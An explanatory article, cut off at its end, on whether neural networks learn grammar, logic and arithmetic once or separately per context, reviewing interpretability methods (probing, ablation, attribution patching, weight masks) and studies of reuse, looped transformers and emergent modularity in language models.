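# Whether neural networks learn grammar, logic and arithmetic once or separately in each context, and what this means for modular design

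## What it means to learn a skill once or many times

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It acquires some ability at grammar, logic and arithmetic because these make text easier to predict, not because anyone programs the rules into it. A model that adds correctly in both a school exercise and a bank statement may use the same internal mechanism each time, or it may have learned two unrelated ones. Its answers alone are not enough to tell which. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to inspect, correct or remove a skill, because if the model has two copies, work on one leaves the other unchanged.

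*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=". The model uses two parallel routes instead of carrying digits as a schoolchild does. One route estimates the size of the answer, the other works out only the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The last-digit route depends on a feature, which is a pattern of activity that an analysis method extracts and that responds to one recognizable thing. This feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9.

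The same feature was also active in texts that are not arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next entry should be 45. In a table of business costs, a column rose by about $9,000 a row, from $26,000-odd to $35,000-odd. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active where the model had to predict the year, which is 1995 because 36 is added to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature in this citation with one for "9 + 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

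The same mechanism seems to handle the last-digit step in the sum, the tables and the citation. The evidence is strongest for the citation, where the swap changed the answer. For the two tables, the evidence is that the feature is active in the right place. The model must also recognize that a volume number and a founding year call for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this across such different texts. It could use one general process or separate ones for journals, star tables and tax estimates. They also describe their cases as selected successes, since their tracing method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example therefore shows that a shared step can exist, but not how common such steps are.

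### Three senses of "from scratch"

People often say that a language model learns arithmetic "from scratch", and the phrase covers three different claims.

Saying that a model learns arithmetic can mean that it starts without any, which is true of standard language models. Before training, the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another) are random, and no layer is reserved for arithmetic or grammar.

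It can also mean that training produces the skill separately for each context in which it is needed, such as a number format, a subject, a language or a position in the input. This is the disputed claim. It does not follow from the lack of a built-in calculator, because a network that starts with no arithmetic skill can still learn a single adder and use it in every context.

Learning a skill can also mean that the model works it out anew as it reads, using examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a prompt might define an invented operation through a few worked cases, and the model then applies it to a new one. The mechanisms behind this ability formed during training, so we can also ask whether they are one general procedure or several.

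### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. The running list at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such models, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something back. If h stands for the stream, then for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling,

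h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ).

The final state of the stream is therefore the original token plus everything the layers have added. Because these contributions are added together, researchers can remove or replace one and let the rest of the computation run.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can see, then copies in information from each of them in proportion to its weight. An MLP block ("multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each of these through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the stream's own size:

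MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

Each number in the middle, after the function σ is applied, is the activation of one neuron. A whole attention head or MLP block counts as a component, which is much larger than a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also extract features that span multiple neurons.

This architecture affects whether a transformer can store a skill in just one place. An MLP block applies the same weights at every position, so an adder that forms in it is available for sums anywhere in the text, though a sum in a table may activate different neurons in the block than a sum in a sentence. But each layer has its own weights, so a standard transformer that needs the same operation at an early layer and again at a late one has to hold two copies.

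Training works by gradient descent. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, measures how little probability the network gave to the token that really came next, and computes for every weight how this error would change if the weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the error and η the size of the step. The program repeats this over datasets that now run to tens of trillions of tokens. L depends only on the predictions. One adder and five adders that predict equally well earn the same score, so nothing in the basic objective decides between them, and one has to look inside the trained network to find out.

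### Modules, specialization and reuse

A module is a part of a network that performs one function and can be changed or removed with little effect on other functions. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, instead counts a system as modular if its subsystems have strong connections inside and weak ones between them, and regards a stack of layers as modular in structure. Even if a stack is modular in this sense, it may not contain a part that performs a function as specific as addition. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define a module by function, as the subset of weights responsible for a specified function.

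They then distinguish two properties that are often both called "modular". A network shows specialization if different parts perform different functions. It shows reuse if the same part performs the same function in every context that requires it. Both come in degrees, and a network can have either without the other.

| | Reuse: the same part adds in every context | No reuse: a different part adds in each context |
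|---|---|---|
| Specialization: the parts that add do nothing else | One adder serves sums, tables and citations. Removing it ends addition everywhere and harms little else. | Sums, tables and citations each have their own adder. Removing one ends addition in that context only. |
| No specialization: the parts that add also do other work | One mass of neurons adds in every context, and also multiplies and recalls dates. Removing it ends all of these together. | The neurons for citations both add and recall journals; the neurons for tables both add and keep track of columns. Removing either set damages one context in several ways. |

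Specialization makes new training less likely to damage old skills, because changing the weights behind one function doesn't affect the others. Reuse makes learning more efficient, because every example of a function trains the same part of the network. It can also widen the range of inputs the network can handle. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that must compute both a × b and (c + d) × e, with a, b, c and d all drawn from the same range. The sum c + d can be larger than any single input. If the network uses one multiplier for both expressions, that multiplier is trained on the larger numbers and can then compute a × b over a wider range than training on a × b alone would allow. In their own experiments on small networks, they found specialization but little reuse.

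Deleting a skill from a model requires both specialization and reuse. The deletion also removes other abilities if the parts that perform the skill are not specialized for it, and it leaves a second copy behind if the model does not reuse those parts across contexts.

### An older argument about minds

Disputes over mental modules are much older than language models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* recounts that the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall proposed that the mind has one faculty for music and another for mathematics. The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered a stricter version in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists his nine marks of a module, which include domain specificity (the module deals with one kind of subject matter) and informational encapsulation (it cannot draw on what the rest of the mind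 knows), but not reuse. Fodor expected modules only in relatively low-level systems, while evolutionary psychologists, using a looser definition, later found them nearly everywhere.

Whether a skill is learned once or many times is more central to a second dispute. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural network models, unlike symbol-based models of the mind, do not require representations that can be combined and recombined. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and they held that networks could reproduce this reliably only by laboriously implementing a symbol system, which would concede that such a system is needed. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, considers the challenge met or nearly so, citing a 2023 training method by Lake and Baroni that teaches networks to recombine what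 they have learned. But this success is behavioral, and a network could handle both sentences either with one representation of "loves" or with two that it learned separately and that happen to agree.

### How researchers look for parts

Probing is the least invasive of the methods. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activity at some layer, and labels each record with a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activity. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries the information. As a check, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success comes more from its own flexibility than from the model. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and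 the model may never use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part for a task. The researcher switches off the part, such as a neuron or a direction in the activity, by setting it to zero or fixing it at its average value, and sees which abilities suffer. If the network then fails at addition but still handles verb agreement, the part matters for addition and not much for agreement. To test for reuse, the researcher ablates the part that matters for plain sums and checks whether sums in citations also fail.

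Activation patching is a more precise kind of replacement that uses two prompts differing in one respect, such as "6 + 9 =" and "6 + 2 =". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it again on the first prompt while replacing one unit's value with the value it had on the second. If the model now gives 8 a higher probability and 15 a lower one, that unit carries information about the second number. The unit's effect is the change in some score M, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

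The trouble is the cost, since every unit needs a run of its own. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons-at-a-position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind. Attribution patching replaces the billions of runs with an estimate. Write a for a unit's activation on the first prompt and a′ for its activation on the second. Then

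estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a.

The first factor is how far the unit would move, and the second is the slope, or how steeply the score responds to a small movement. A neuron that would rise from 0.2 to 1.2, with a slope of −0.5, gets an estimated effect of 1 × −0.5 = −0.5. Two forward runs provide the activations, and one backward run, the same calculation that training uses, provides the slopes for all units at once.

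The estimate treats a curve as a straight line, so it goes wrong where the curve bends. If the slope is flat at the starting point, the score is near zero however much the unit matters, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. The usual remedy is to average the slope at several points between the two prompts' activations. Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can hide a unit that matters. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in a GPT-2 test. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all units by the estimate and then patching the top ones exactly.

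The units or connections that such a search finds form a circuit, the set that researchers identify as causing the model's behavior on a task. One well-understood circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. In small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks, the circuit uses two kinds of attention head. A head in the first layer writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in the second layer, called the induction head, attends to the position with that information and copies its token, C. The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, and it is a main mechanism of in-context learning in these small models.

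Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient for a behavior. It is necessary if ablating it damages the behavior. It is sufficient if the behavior survives when they keep the circuit intact and overwrite everything else with activity from a contrasting prompt. Few small circuits pass both tests, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behavior. A faithfulness score measures sufficiency, commonly on a scale where 0 corresponds to the fully overwritten model and 1 to the intact one. To study whether a model reuses a circuit across tasks, researchers can measure cross-task faithfulness. For example, they can keep the circuit found on plain sums, overwrite everything outside it, and measure how well the model still completes citations.

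### Measuring overlap

A comparison that takes less compute is to count the units two circuits share. The standard measure is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Suppose that plain sums and citations each have a circuit of 1,000 neurons and that 200 neurons belong to both. Together the circuits contain 1,000 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,800 distinct neurons, so the index is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. Even if each circuit shared half its neurons with the other, the index would be only 500/1,500, or one third.

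Whether 0.11 is a lot depends on how much overlap to expect by chance. In a model with a million neurons, a circuit of 1,000 contains a thousandth of them, so two unrelated circuits of that size would share about one neuron. Sharing 200 is far above that, but 80 percent of each circuit's neurons still belong to that circuit alone. People who believe in shared machinery and people who believe in separate solutions can therefore both cite this result accurately.

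The overlap expected by chance depends on where the circuits are. If both are in the same few layers, and those layers contain 50,000 neurons in total, unrelated circuits would share about 20 neurons. Measuring the baseline avoids such assumptions. When Lindsey and colleagues measured how many features a paragraph and its translation have in common, they compared the result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

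The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If a circuit of 200 neurons lies wholly inside one of 1,000, the index is only 0.2, even though the smaller circuit shares all its neurons with the larger one. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 in this case. They also warn that counting shared units can mislead, because two tasks can use the same units while relying on different weights for the computation.

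A count also doesn't show what the shared neurons do. In the example, the 200 might do the addition, while the other 800 in each circuit recognize sums or citations. Or the 200 might help write digits at the output, while each circuit adds in its own way. Ablating them would break both tasks in either case, so distinguishing the two requires a control, such as a prompt that has the model copy a number without adding anything.

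## The view that networks relearn the same skill for each setting

On this view, a network that needs the same operation in two settings will usually learn it twice. The training objective does not reward reuse, and gradient descent often learns a second copy more easily than a connection to the existing one. The original evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who trained small networks on tasks where one mechanism could do two jobs and then tested whether it did.

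### Masks over frozen weights

Their method works on individual weights instead of whole neurons. It starts with a network that has already learned a whole task and freezes its weights. Each weight wᵢ then gets a switch bᵢ, which is either 1 or 0, so that the network runs with

wᵢ′ = bᵢ wᵢ.

A second round of training sets the switches. The training program shows the network only part of the task, such as the additions without the multiplications, and adjusts the probability that each switch is on, starting from 90 percent. It minimizes

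L(part of the task) + α Σ lᵢ,

where L is the error, lᵢ is the log-odds that switch i is on, and α sets how heavily the program penalizes switches that stay on. Weights that this part of the task doesn't need drop out, and the remaining ones form its mask. The switches are all-or-nothing because a dial that could scale each weight up or down might turn the network into one that computes something else.

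Setting α too low leaves unused weights in every mask and makes sharing look greater than it is, while setting it too high removes weights the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raised α until accuracy on the full task began to fall, then lowered it.

A mask also allows an ablation, in which the researcher switches off exactly the weights it contains and keeps the rest.

### Addition and multiplication

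To test for specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and keep only the last two digits of the result (arithmetic modulo 100). Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The researchers tried a feedforward network, which is a plain stack of layers, and an LSTM, an older design that applies the same weights at each time step and carries a memory from one step to the next.

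The masks for addition and multiplication showed some specialization, overlapping less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which alone limits the overlap index to at most 1/3.8, or about 0.26.

However, the weights for the two operations were far from fully separate. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights used for addition from the feedforward network, it still got 69 percent of multiplications right, but removing the weights used for multiplication cut its accuracy on addition to 20 percent. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights destroyed performance on both operations.

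### Two sums, two adders

In the test for reuse, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to produce a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each pair had its own input and output units. Both sums use the same operation on numbers from the same range, so one adder in the hidden layers would be enough for both.

A feedforward network can't use one adder for two sums at the same time, so Csordás and colleagues ran it twice, each time with one pair of numbers set to zero. They ran the LSTM both with the two pairs present throughout and with one pair at a time. Then they switched off the weights in the mask for a + b. Chance accuracy is 1 percent.

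| Network | a + b, weights removed in all layers | c + d, weights removed in all layers | a + b, removed in hidden layers only | c + d, removed in hidden layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% | 7% | 62% |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | 2% | 100% | 16% | 97% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% | 96% | 25% | 94% |

Removing weights in all layers overstates how separate the two sums are, because the design of the test guarantees part of the result. Only a + b uses the weights attached to the units for a and b, so removing them breaks that sum and can't affect c + d. The hidden-layer columns avoid this problem, and there the LSTM's two sums still look almost independent, while the feedforward network's 62 percent suggests some sharing. The separation was less clear in the reverse test, where Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden weights for c + d and the LSTM that saw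 one pair at a time fell to 76 percent on a + b.

Another result is harder to interpret. When Csordás and colleagues kept all the input and output weights, including those that no mask had kept, the networks scored around 90 percent on both sums even without the hidden weights for one of them. The researchers suggest that such a network contains several subnetworks that can each add, though they leave the cause open. If so, the network has more than two adders, and deleting the one that a mask picks out does not remove the network's ability to add.

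To test whether the method could detect sharing, the researchers took trained feedforward networks and overwrote one pair's input and output weights with copies of the other pair's, so that both pairs reached the hidden layers in identical form. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. This also shows that a network of this design could have used one adder for both pairs, but training had not produced that solution.

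Csordás and colleagues found a similar result with images of handwritten digits. A network learned to classify the images, then learned the task again several times, each time with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed way. Each new task requires only a new first layer that undoes the shuffle, and the researchers supplied a fresh first layer every time. The network could therefore have shared nearly all its later weights between tasks, but it shared less than 20 percent of them while it still had unused ones. Sharing rose once the unused weights ran out. It also rose when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for old weights, but this requires knowing in advance what the network should reuse.

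### Rules or combinations

Networks may also relearn a rule for each combination of words it applies to. SCAN is a set of artificial commands that a network must translate into moves, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Networks tend to fail when their training data contains "jump" only by itself and the test uses it in combinations such as "jump twice". One explanation is that the network has learned a general rule for "twice", but the training data didn't teach it that "jump" is the kind of word the rule applies to.

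Csordás and colleagues ruled out that explanation by training an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of combinations. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted data, which still contains examples of every rule. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. If the networks used general rules, the weights that handle "walk twice" should also have handled "jump twice". In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights that produce JUMP, which suggests that the network detected separate patterns that call for JUMP.

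They found the same kind of drop in a transformer trained on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems. They chose five kinds of problem, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. Masks trained on the easy problems did worse on the hard ones, although the same rules govern both.

This is weaker evidence for duplication than the double-addition test. A mask that keeps only the weights needed for easy problems may remove those that handle longer numbers or more terms, and a network with one general procedure could need those weights too. The same doubt partly applies to SCAN, since a network needs less to produce a single JUMP than to place several in a sequence.

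### Why a second copy can be easier than a shared one

In the networks that both added and multiplied, the two operations shared some weights, mostly near the inputs and outputs they had in common. The networks that added two pairs of numbers shared few weights between the two additions, which had separate inputs and outputs. Sharing therefore depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

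Csordás and colleagues propose that routing makes reuse difficult. Suppose a network already has an adder for a and b. To use it for c and d as well, the network must convert those numbers into the form the adder works with, then send the result to different outputs, all without disturbing a + b. A programmer could call the same function twice, but an ordinary network has no equivalent of a function call. The weights that move a number within the network also change how it is represented, unless they have a special structure that training seems to have difficulty finding. A second adder needs no such coordination, because gradient descent can build it to work with c and d in whatever form they already have.

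They suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. The check with copied weights supports it, because one adder could handle both pairs once it received the numbers in the same form.

### Copies that depth requires

Routing makes it hard for a network to learn to share a skill across settings, but depth can make sharing impossible, because each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a × b + c × d, where one layer can do both multiplications in parallel. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so a later layer has to do it with its own learned copy of multiplication.

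Most of the evidence on this point concerns facts, which are easier to trace than multiplications. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. To find where each step happens, they inserted internal states from the query into another prompt, which led the model to describe what each state encoded. In Meta's 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, first became readable around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17.

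Models often failed these queries even when they could state both facts separately. If the later layers lack the second fact, returning the computation to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues took the state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and continued the computation from there. Across six models, this repaired between 32 and 66 percent of the failures. They counted a query as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so the figures are an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve, and some repairs may have happened by chance.

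Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, observed the duplication directly in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. The training data contained 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, plus two-step questions that combined facts but drew on only 95 percent of them. Long after the network had fitted its training data, it learned to answer new two-step questions about those facts almost perfectly. It never learned to answer questions that combined facts from the remaining 5 percent, even after two million training steps.

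The lower layers looked up the first fact, and the upper layers looked up the second in a separate store. This store held another copy of the facts that had been used as a second step in training. It held no copies of the isolated facts, because training had never used them as a second step.

Storing two copies of the facts still takes less space than memorizing every answer. In this setup, two complete sets of facts come to 80,000 items, whereas memorizing every training question would mean storing the 40,000 facts plus about 274,000 answers. Wang and colleagues think this difference eventually moves the network from memorizing answers to combining facts. The network needs two copies because its layers run in only one direction, so it can't use a single copy for lookups in sequence.

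Their second task, which serves as a control, is to determine which of two people is older. This requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The same kind of transformer kept one copy of the facts in its lower layers and looked up both ages in parallel. It also succeeded with isolated facts. These networks therefore did not duplicate facts when the order of the steps let them use one copy, which counts against the strongest version of the relearning view.

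Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the two-step design with questions that mixed the two groups of facts. Their network succeeded when only the first step used an isolated fact and failed whenever the second step did. They attribute the failure to what the upper layers learn from isolated facts. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into an output word, which a simple linear map can do almost exactly as well. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, and training on isolated facts never taught them to do that.

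### Looped transformers

If separate weights at each depth cause the duplication, sharing weights across depth should remove it. A looped transformer passes text through the same block of layers several times, so one stored copy of a fact is available at every step. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this by giving the first four and last four layers of their network the same weights. The network then began to combine isolated facts, though slowly.

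Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared four-layer blocks that ran one, two, four or eight times. The block that ran once failed completely on questions that combined isolated facts, and so did an ordinary eight-layer transformer that used as much computation as two loops. The looped versions learned to answer these questions, after about 7,000 passes through the data with two loops and 2,000 with four.

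They also found that a model trained with eight loops, on chains of up to 12 facts, could follow chains of 19 facts when it ran for extra loops. No training example had required a thirteenth lookup, so this result is difficult to explain unless the model reuses its lookup procedure. However, running too many loops made the answers worse.

Kohli and colleagues cite a larger 2025 comparison by Saunshi and colleagues, who trained models on 250 billion tokens of text. Looped models leaned more toward reasoning than ordinary models of the same effective depth but had the drawback of being worse at memorizing, as one would expect, since they have fewer weights in which to store facts.

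Sharing the weights doesn't always solve the routing problem. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on facts about two separate sets of 500 entities but on two-step questions about only one set. It correctly answered 71.1 percent of new questions about that set and 8.3 percent about the other. The model had found the right intermediate entity after the first loop, and its output layer assigned that entity a probability of essentially 1. But the internal vector for the entity had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector that represents the same entity when it enters as a token, where 1 would mean that the two vectors point in the same direction.

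Fu and colleagues then mixed the internal vector with the entity's ordinary input vector in roughly equal parts, without further training. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on both sets. The model had stored the facts and had a block that could look them up, but the intermediate result reached that block in the wrong form. This fits the routing explanation that Csordás and colleagues gave for the double-addition test.

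The looped model that Zhang and colleagues trained had a corresponding similarity of 0.68 and correctly answered 84 percent of questions in which both facts were isolated. Its test was easier because the entities in its isolated facts also appeared in other facts that training did combine. On ordinary-language questions built from Wikidata, looped models scored 62 to 66 percent when both facts were isolated.

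In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence of reuse from experiments on a looped model that Kohli and colleagues had released. Partway through a chain of ten facts, they replaced the part of the model's internal state that encodes the current entity. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different relation, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5 percent of cases. Replacements that encoded a different entity redirected the rest of the chain. The later steps therefore seem to use the same representation of an entity however the model reached it.

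A model that reuses the same weights on every loop need not perform the same operation each time. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped models to follow an eight-step path through a graph. Some loops advanced one step and others two, while loops run after the model had reached its destination left the answer unchanged. Wu and colleagues could select among these behaviors by applying a learned linear map to the model's state between loops, with the shared weights frozen. With one map, an extra loop moved one step in 99.6 percent of cases, and with another it moved two steps in 98.2 percent.

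Attention does much to determine which procedure a network uses. Wu and colleagues asked Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, who holds a letter after eight people have passed it on. The model got none of the questions right without steering, but it got 248 of 256 right when they transplanted only the attention patterns of selected heads from a steered run. One block of weights can thus hold several procedures and select among them, so a looped model could still contain two separate adders.

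### How far the case extends to language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on one narrow task, which have little need to save space. The feedforward network that learned addition and multiplication had five layers of 2,000 units, although layers of 400, 400 and 200 were enough for the task, so a spare copy of a skill would take up almost none of the capacity it needed. A language model has to fit grammar, facts and many languages into its weights, so duplicate copies use space needed for other things. In the experiment with shuffled digits, sharing increased as space ran out. It is still unknown how much limited space increases sharing in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

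The double-addition test also used separate input units for each pair of numbers, while in a language model every token enters through the same table of vectors, and each layer applies the same weights at every position. If sharing depends on where inputs enter and outputs leave the network, this arrangement should encourage sharing. The model still has a routing problem, because "17" in a table and "seventeen" in a story enter as different vectors with different surroundings, and the model must bring them into a common form before one adder can handle both.

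Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same last-digit feature in a plain sum and a journal citation, which shows that a commercial model can reuse a learned part across settings at least sometimes. Researchers have also reported other shared parts that large models learned without anyone designing them, as well as arithmetic that seems to rely on many narrow rules of thumb. The argument from depth is less open to the objection about size, because Biran and colleagues found signs of the effect in general-purpose models with up to 70 billion weights.

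Another reply is that language models can write out their reasoning. A model runs through all its layers again for every token it produces. Once it has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is part of the text, and the early layers can use it to look up Lennon's spouse. The model then needs only one copy of each fact, and only one multiplier to compute a × b × c if it first writes down a × b. Writing also avoids the mismatch that Fu and colleagues found, because a written word returns to the network as its ordinary input vector. Biran and colleagues expected written reasoning to work far better than their method of returning states to earlier layers.

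Running the same weights again lets a network reuse a skill but doesn't guarantee that it will. The LSTM that received one pair of numbers at a time ran the same weights on both sums, but each sum relied on a largely separate subset of them. The comparison with language models is imperfect because the LSTM's two pairs had separate input units, which written numbers do not. Still, a language model could use different adders for differently worded sums on every pass. Writing out steps also can't help with work that the model must finish before it produces the next word, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

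## The view that shared modules form without being built in

Csordás and colleagues tested networks that were each trained on a few narrow tasks. A language model learns a wide range of skills from the same text, and some researchers think this leads it to develop specialized parts, each shared by many tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence for this view in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

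### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In the human brain, largely different networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues asked whether language models have the same division. They assembled eight language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and 20 formal reasoning tasks: nine in arithmetic, four in logic and seven in computer code and simple algorithms. They also included nine physical tasks, such as judging whether an object floats or sinks, and nine social tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

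Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in a detail that changes the right answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers used attribution patching at the last token before the answer to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the model's choice between the two answers. They added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

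They did this for six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They included a task for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25 percent of pairs.

### Overlap and ablation

Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average raw overlap (Jaccard index) of 12.9 percent, against 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. The gap appeared in all six models. Given only the overlaps and the number of groups, an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups that came close to the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

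They then tested whether the neurons causally affect the model's answers. They ran the model on a prompt from one task, but set the neurons most important for another task to the values they would have had on the paired prompt. For example, they might give the model "132 − 129 =" but set the top multiplication neurons to their values for "130 − 129 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

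The domains differ considerably. The last two columns of this table give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after ablating the top neurons for a task in the domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
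| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages because its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19 points instead of 26. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of loss is not statistically significant.

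An overlap of 12.9 percent is also less sharing than "shared module" suggests. Two sets of equal size with that overlap have about 23 percent of their neurons in common, so more than three quarters of a task's top neurons are not among the top neurons of a typical task in the same domain. For tasks in different domains, where the overlap is 3.0 percent, the shared portion is about 6 percent. Both overlaps are still far above the 0.05 percent or so expected for two random sets of this size.

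The separation is also strongest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues widened the selection to the top 5 percent, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent between them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of this. But ablation showed the same trend in Qwen2.5-32B, where replacing the top 5 percent lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains.

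The type of ablation matters even more for removing a skill. Giving a neuron its value from the other prompt removes information and also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered scores on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, while fixing the same neurons at their average values lowered them by 8.0 points and setting them to zero lowered them by 6.2. The losses were still larger within domains than between them, so there is still evidence for specialization. But switching off the top neurons for one formal task leaves most of the model's ability on the others intact.

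### Similar prompts and similar answers

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by measuring the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways and grouping the tasks by each measure. Of the four measures, SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors that reflect human judgments of similarity, matched the four domains best. It scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors scored only 0.04.

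The researchers also tested whether belonging to the same domain predicts overlap between two tasks after controlling for their similarity. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the coefficient was 0.14 with SBERT and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the others. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain only part of the overlap.

As a second check, they ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right in 77 percent of pairs on the language tasks but in only 3 to 9 percent on the three kinds of reasoning, mostly because it favored the same answer for both prompts. Overlap was still 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but this came mainly from the language tasks. Without those, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was borderline statistically significant.

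Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organization depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. GPT-2 doesn't show the full pattern, so the prompts and method alone aren't enough to produce it. But GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so its representations of physical and social situations are probably much cruder. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning ability from the effect of knowing more about the subject.

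Neither check accounts for the form of the answers. The analysis uses the last token before the answer, where a model is preparing what to write. Most arithmetic tasks and many code tasks end in a number, while several social tasks end in an emotion. A neuron that helps choose between digits could rank high for both addition and code without doing any calculation the two share.

### Language units, but few reasoning units

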